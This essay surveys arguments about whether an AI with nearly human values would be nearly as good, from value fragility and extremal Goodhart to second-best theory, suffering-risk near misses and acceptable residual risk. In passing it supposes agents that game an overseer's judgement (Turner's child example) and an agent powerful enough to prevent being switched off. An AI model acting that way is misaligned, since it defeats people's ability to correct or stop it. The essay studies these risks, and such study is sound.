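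## Whether nearly human values would be nearly as good

Limits on optimisation, such as quantilizing, matter most if a powerful agent with slightly wrong values would do great harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Value is Fragile* that such an agent would. He claims the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it inherit human morals in detail, including the standards by which people revise their morals.

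### The argument that value is fragile

The argument has three premises:

1. Human values have many parts, and most possible minds would not share them.
2. Some of these parts are so important that a future without one of them is worthless, even if it has all the others.
3. A powerful agent will take the world to an extreme where the missing part matters, and nobody will be left who wants to restore it.

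Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. An agent with every human value except the wish to avoid repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another agent might value the feelings people enjoy, but not the things those feelings are about. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third might make real discoveries but have no experiences, so nobody would enjoy them. Yudkowsky is not sure that this last agent is possible.

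In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a comment thread on the essay, one reader suggested that boredom is useful to creatures with roughly human brain power, because one that keeps repeating itself has probably settled for a mediocre solution. Yudkowsky had already addressed this in the essay, arguing that most agents would explore for as long as exploring was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. People want novelty even when it brings no further benefit, and he regards that as an accident of evolution.

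Yudkowsky does not think every difference from human values would be fatal. He would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings with goals he could not understand. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only these. On this view, value is like a language model's safety basin in that it drops steeply in some directions and stays level in others. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes a stronger claim from him, that value falls rapidly as soon as one begins to alter an exact description of worthwhile happiness.

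The third premise depends on how power is distributed. Another reader in the thread agreed that relentlessly optimising imprecise values would probably make the universe dull, but thought this would happen only if a single agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everything else.

### Missing values and misjudged weights

All of Yudkowsky's examples remove a value completely. A small model shows why this matters. Suppose a good future needs both pleasure and novelty, and an agent gives them shares x and y of a fixed amount of resources. Let the worth of the result be √(xy), which is zero if either share is zero and highest when the shares are equal.

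Suppose the agent maximises x^(1−w) × y^w instead, where w is the weight it gives to novelty. It then spends a share w of the resources on novelty.

| Weight on novelty | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1% | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth, compared with the best possible | 100% | 98% | 60% | 20% | 0 |

Every agent in the table is a perfect optimiser, yet a modest error in the weights loses only 2 per cent of the value, whereas leaving novelty out loses all of it.

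An error in how the values combine can be as bad as an omission. An agent that maximises 0.51x + 0.49y gives the two values almost equal weight, but it adds them instead of multiplying them, so it spends everything on x, pleasure, and the result is worthless. As with the proxies that omit an attribute or trade attributes off wrongly, the size of the error in the weights does not determine how much harm it does.

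### Learned values and learned faces

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, doubts that AI systems would make the kind of error in Yudkowsky's examples. Someone describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils. A model trained on photographs also learns faces imperfectly, but the faces it generates usually look right. Grace expects a system that learned about human flourishing from many examples to come much closer to human values than a written description would. Even a written description might be quite good if a hundred people worked on it for a hundred years.

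The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that nobody knows which distance to use. Two futures may be almost the same in a network's internal representation but disastrously different to a person. The relevant distance is in the space where the learner makes its errors, and an error that is small there may be large in human terms. Adversarial examples show that this can happen with images.

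Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered that networks can use data to learn the right measure of distance. Simple hand-written rules for recognising objects are fragile too, but models that learn to recognise them work well. Wentworth agreed that models trained on richer data would probably learn a human-like concept of a tree, but did not expect the same for values. A model needs something like the concept of a tree to predict what it will see, but it could predict the world without any concept of value. People also disagree far more about values than about trees.

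Part of their disagreement was about what would count as success. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted a way to check the result beforehand, as an engineer would run simulations before building the world's largest bridge.

The comparison with faces also depends on how the system uses its knowledge. Models can generate typical faces well. But when researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a network, without further constraints, they usually get noisy patterns that don't resemble anything. Grace's objection is therefore stronger for systems that aim at typical good outcomes than for systems that search for the highest-scoring one.

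### Applying the argument to people

Carlsmith gives a more general version of the argument. Suppose a slightly wrong measure of value agrees fairly well with the true one among familiar options. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger space of options, where the two measures may be unrelated. If they are, an outcome's top score on the wrong measure is no evidence of its true value, so we should expect the outcome to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Researchers call this "extremal Goodhart".

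Carlsmith does not consider this a proof, because it leaves open when and why the two measures diverge. In a later essay, he describes values that are not fragile in this way. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied in a world run by an agent that wants as many as possible. Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering may be content with any world that contains little of it. An agent that gives some weight to what others want may leave them well off even if its other values differ from theirs.

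The argument also doesn't specify how much two sets of values must differ, so it seems to apply between people. Some of Carlsmith's friends see nothing wrong with repeating the best experience forever or living in a machine that supplies perfect experiences. By Yudkowsky's standards, they would destroy almost all value if they controlled the future. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians want the least suffering. They agree about many ordinary choices, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. Taken to its limit, the argument even gives people reason to distrust their future selves, whose values might change after they read a book or fall in love.

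One reply is that people would agree after enough reflection, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that still needs a defence. He thinks a great many people would do far better than an agent that cares only about paperclips. If he is right, either human values are closer together than the argument requires, or small differences do less damage than it implies. Finding out which is true could help show how much damage such differences would do in AI systems.

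### Agents that do not maximise

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the assumption that an agent with values must look for the outcome that scores highest on them. In his account, values are influences on decisions. Someone who likes sweets has thousands of small dispositions, such as reaching for a sweet when they see one or planning to get some when hungry. If one disappeared, the person would still like sweets in the normal way.

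Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One child cares only about doing what she would judge to be hard work. The more inventive this child becomes, the more ways it finds to win her approval without working hard, so she would have to judge correctly every plan the child could think of. The other child cares about working hard. If this child can reflect on its own thinking, it has a reason to avoid plans that would fool it into believing it was working, because they would not lead to more work.

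If Turner is right, an AI system can have imperfect values without seeking out their worst errors, which weakens the third premise for agents of this kind. Developers would still have to train such an agent, and Turner acknowledges open questions about how. The account also does not help when a value is missing, since an agent that never came to care about conscious experience would have no reason to protect it, however moderately it pursued its other aims.

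### Correcting errors in time

Grace's other objection is that people may be able to correct an AI system before its errors do lasting damage. Many powerful forces, including corporations and political competition, are already not aligned with human values in general, and laws and social pressure keep them partly under control. She thinks the outcome with AI depends on whether people can correct errors faster than the systems gain influence. Errors would be easier to correct in an agent that asks permission before doing anything irreversible.

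According to the Transformer news article *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he believed current methods would be enough. He wrote that alignment had proved easier than people once thought, since developers can survive repeated failures and learn from them. He thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because models need a lot of capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far progressed smoothly. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, similarly argued that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

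But Leike also told Transformer that researchers had so far been working in "easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, expected many methods to start failing once models are far more capable than people. The case for correction therefore depends on how long people can keep finding and reversing mistakes. Nearly human values may be good enough if people can do this indefinitely, but any errors that remain when they lose that ability could become permanent.

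### The theorem of the second best

An improvement in an agent's values may make the result worse. Economists have long known of a similar problem. The best possible state of an economy has to meet many conditions at once. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if something prevents one of these conditions from being met, meeting the others is in general no longer desirable, even when it is possible.

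*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) illustrates the idea with a chocolate cake. A cook who has forgotten to buy chocolate should bake something else or buy a cake, rather than follow the rest of the recipe.

The proof, as set out by Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, starts with a society that chooses quantities of n goods to maximise welfare F, subject to a limit G on what it can produce. At the optimum, every good i satisfies

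F_i/F_n = G_i/G_n

where F_i and G_i are the rates at which F and G change as the quantity of good i increases. The left side is the rate at which consumers can swap good i for good n without any change in welfare. The right side is the rate at which producers can switch from making one to making the other.

Suppose that for good 1, the left side is fixed at k times the right side, where k is not 1. Maximising welfare under this extra constraint multiplies the right side of the other conditions by new factors. These factors equal 1 only if F and G satisfy strict conditions known as separability, and it would be surprising if they did in an economy with thousands of products.

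A factory provides a numerical example. If it makes Q units, they sell for 120 − Q dollars each. Each unit costs 20 dollars to make and causes 40 dollars' worth of pollution damage. Welfare is the total amount that buyers would be willing to pay, minus both costs:

60Q − Q²/2

This is highest at 60 units. A market reaches that output if competition lowers the price to the cost producers pay and a tax makes them pay for the pollution.

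| | Conditions met | Output | Welfare ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly without tax | 0 | 50 | 1,750 |
| Monopoly with tax | 1 | 30 | 1,350 |
| Competition without tax | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Competition with tax | 2 | 60 | 1,800 |

A monopolist restricts output to raise the price, while a producer who does not pay for pollution makes too much. In the untaxed monopoly, these two faults nearly cancel out, so meeting neither condition is almost as good as meeting both and much better than meeting only one.

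Closeness still guarantees low harm here if we measure it by output instead of by the number of unmet conditions, which is misleading. The loss of welfare is exactly half the square of the distance between actual output and 60 units. Wiens stresses that Lipsey and Lancaster assumed continuous functions, so small changes in the quantities make only small changes in welfare.

Wiens extends the theorem from economic policy to ideals such as freedom, equality and security. If a society cannot reach the ideal balance between two of them, it should not necessarily aim for the ideal balance among the rest. Something similar could be true of an AI system's values. Suppose a medical AI overrates the benefits of a drug but is also too reluctant to prescribe anything. If developers correct only the reluctance, more patients will get a drug they do not need.

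### Near misses that could cause more suffering

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, considers a more extreme possibility, that an AI system with almost human values might create huge numbers of minds, which a system that cares only about paperclips would have no interest in doing. If the system were mistaken about what is good for those minds, it could cause suffering on an enormous scale. Tomasik calls such cases near misses.

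In his simplest example, a system has a perfect representation of human values, but an error reverses their sign. It then tries to bring about whatever people consider worst. His more realistic example is a system that tries to fill the universe with happy creatures but has a slightly wrong concept of happiness, so the minds it creates might suffer from depression or anxiety.

Tomasik also gives examples from ordinary life. In some places, Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free. This has become a business in which hunters trap birds to sell to people who will release them. If the buyers did not care about animals at all, nobody would trap birds for this purpose.

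He adds a rough calculation about reversed signs. Suppose the future would normally contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. A system that opposes suffering can prevent at most that millionth, but if the sign of this value is reversed, the system causes the maximum. Giving the system this value therefore increases expected suffering if the chance of a reversal is more than one in a million.

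On this view, the risk of a near miss is almost zero if nobody tries to give AI systems human values, and zero if developers succeed perfectly. The risk peaks somewhere in between, so more alignment research could raise or lower it, depending on which side of the peak we are on. The pressure gauge that was more dangerous when only slightly wrong follows the same pattern.

There are several objections, some of which Tomasik raises himself. Engineers can guard against a reversed sign with error-correcting memory, independent checks and separate teams that each specify the values. An indifferent system might also cause great suffering, for example by simulating minds in pain because the results were useful to it, while a system with nearly human values might at least avoid the worst agony. Tomasik does not claim to know which kind of system would cause more suffering overall. The peak also describes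 only one kind of risk and leaves out the good that a successfully aligned system could do. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) treats advanced AI as both a source of such risks and a possible remedy for them.

Whether these systems count as near misses depends on how we measure distance. A reversed sign may change a single character in a program, but it makes the system rank the best outcomes as the worst. If we measure the largest difference in value over all outcomes, or the angle between the two objectives, the reversed values are as far from human values as possible. The mistaken concept of happiness is also far off when measured by the largest difference, because the system gives a high value to miserable lives. A developer who could keep the error small for every outcome would rule out both cases. But tests on familiar outcomes could easily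 miss the mistaken concept, since it might go wrong only for kinds of mind that do not exist yet.

### Acceptable misalignment

In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) consider how much misalignment to tolerate in robots that keep learning after deployment. They argue that full alignment is impossible because people disagree about whose values to follow and which to include, because values change, and because it may not be possible to teach a machine all their details and exceptions. They also reject the assumption that a more closely aligned system is always more acceptable, since even a very closely aligned one might learn something intolerable.

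Their proposal concerns residual risk, the potential for harm that remains after developers have taken all available precautions. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to ensure that this risk is acceptable, but the Act does not fully define the word. van Lier and colleagues set three conditions:

- **The risk is limited.** This depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are, and whether the harm is reversible. Frequent failures may be tolerable if people can easily repair the damage, while a low probability does not make a catastrophe acceptable. Small risks can also add up.
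- **The risk is justified.** It matters who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who can get compensation. A majority may accept a technology that places all the danger on a few workers.
- **The judgement is open to revision.** A playground that was once safe can start to burn children as summers get hotter.

To meet these conditions, van Lier and colleagues want developers to introduce robots in stages. Developers would first establish what a robot can and cannot do, then match it to a suitable setting. They would test what it learns in public places before allowing it into private homes, and could stop or change course at any stage.

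A single measure of distance from human values is not enough to tell whether a system meets these conditions. Suppose two household robots each make one mistake in 10,000 tasks. One drops a plate, while the other gives the wrong medicine, and only to people with dementia, who are unlikely to notice. The second robot puts people who cannot protect themselves at severe risk. A useful measure would have to weight errors by the harm they do and show who suffers it. It would also need regular updating, because a change in people's values or circumstances can leave a robot further from what they want even if its behaviour stays the same.

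The proposal works best for systems that people can still switch off. If an agent were powerful enough to prevent that, nobody could act on a revised judgement, so even a small misalignment would fail the third condition.
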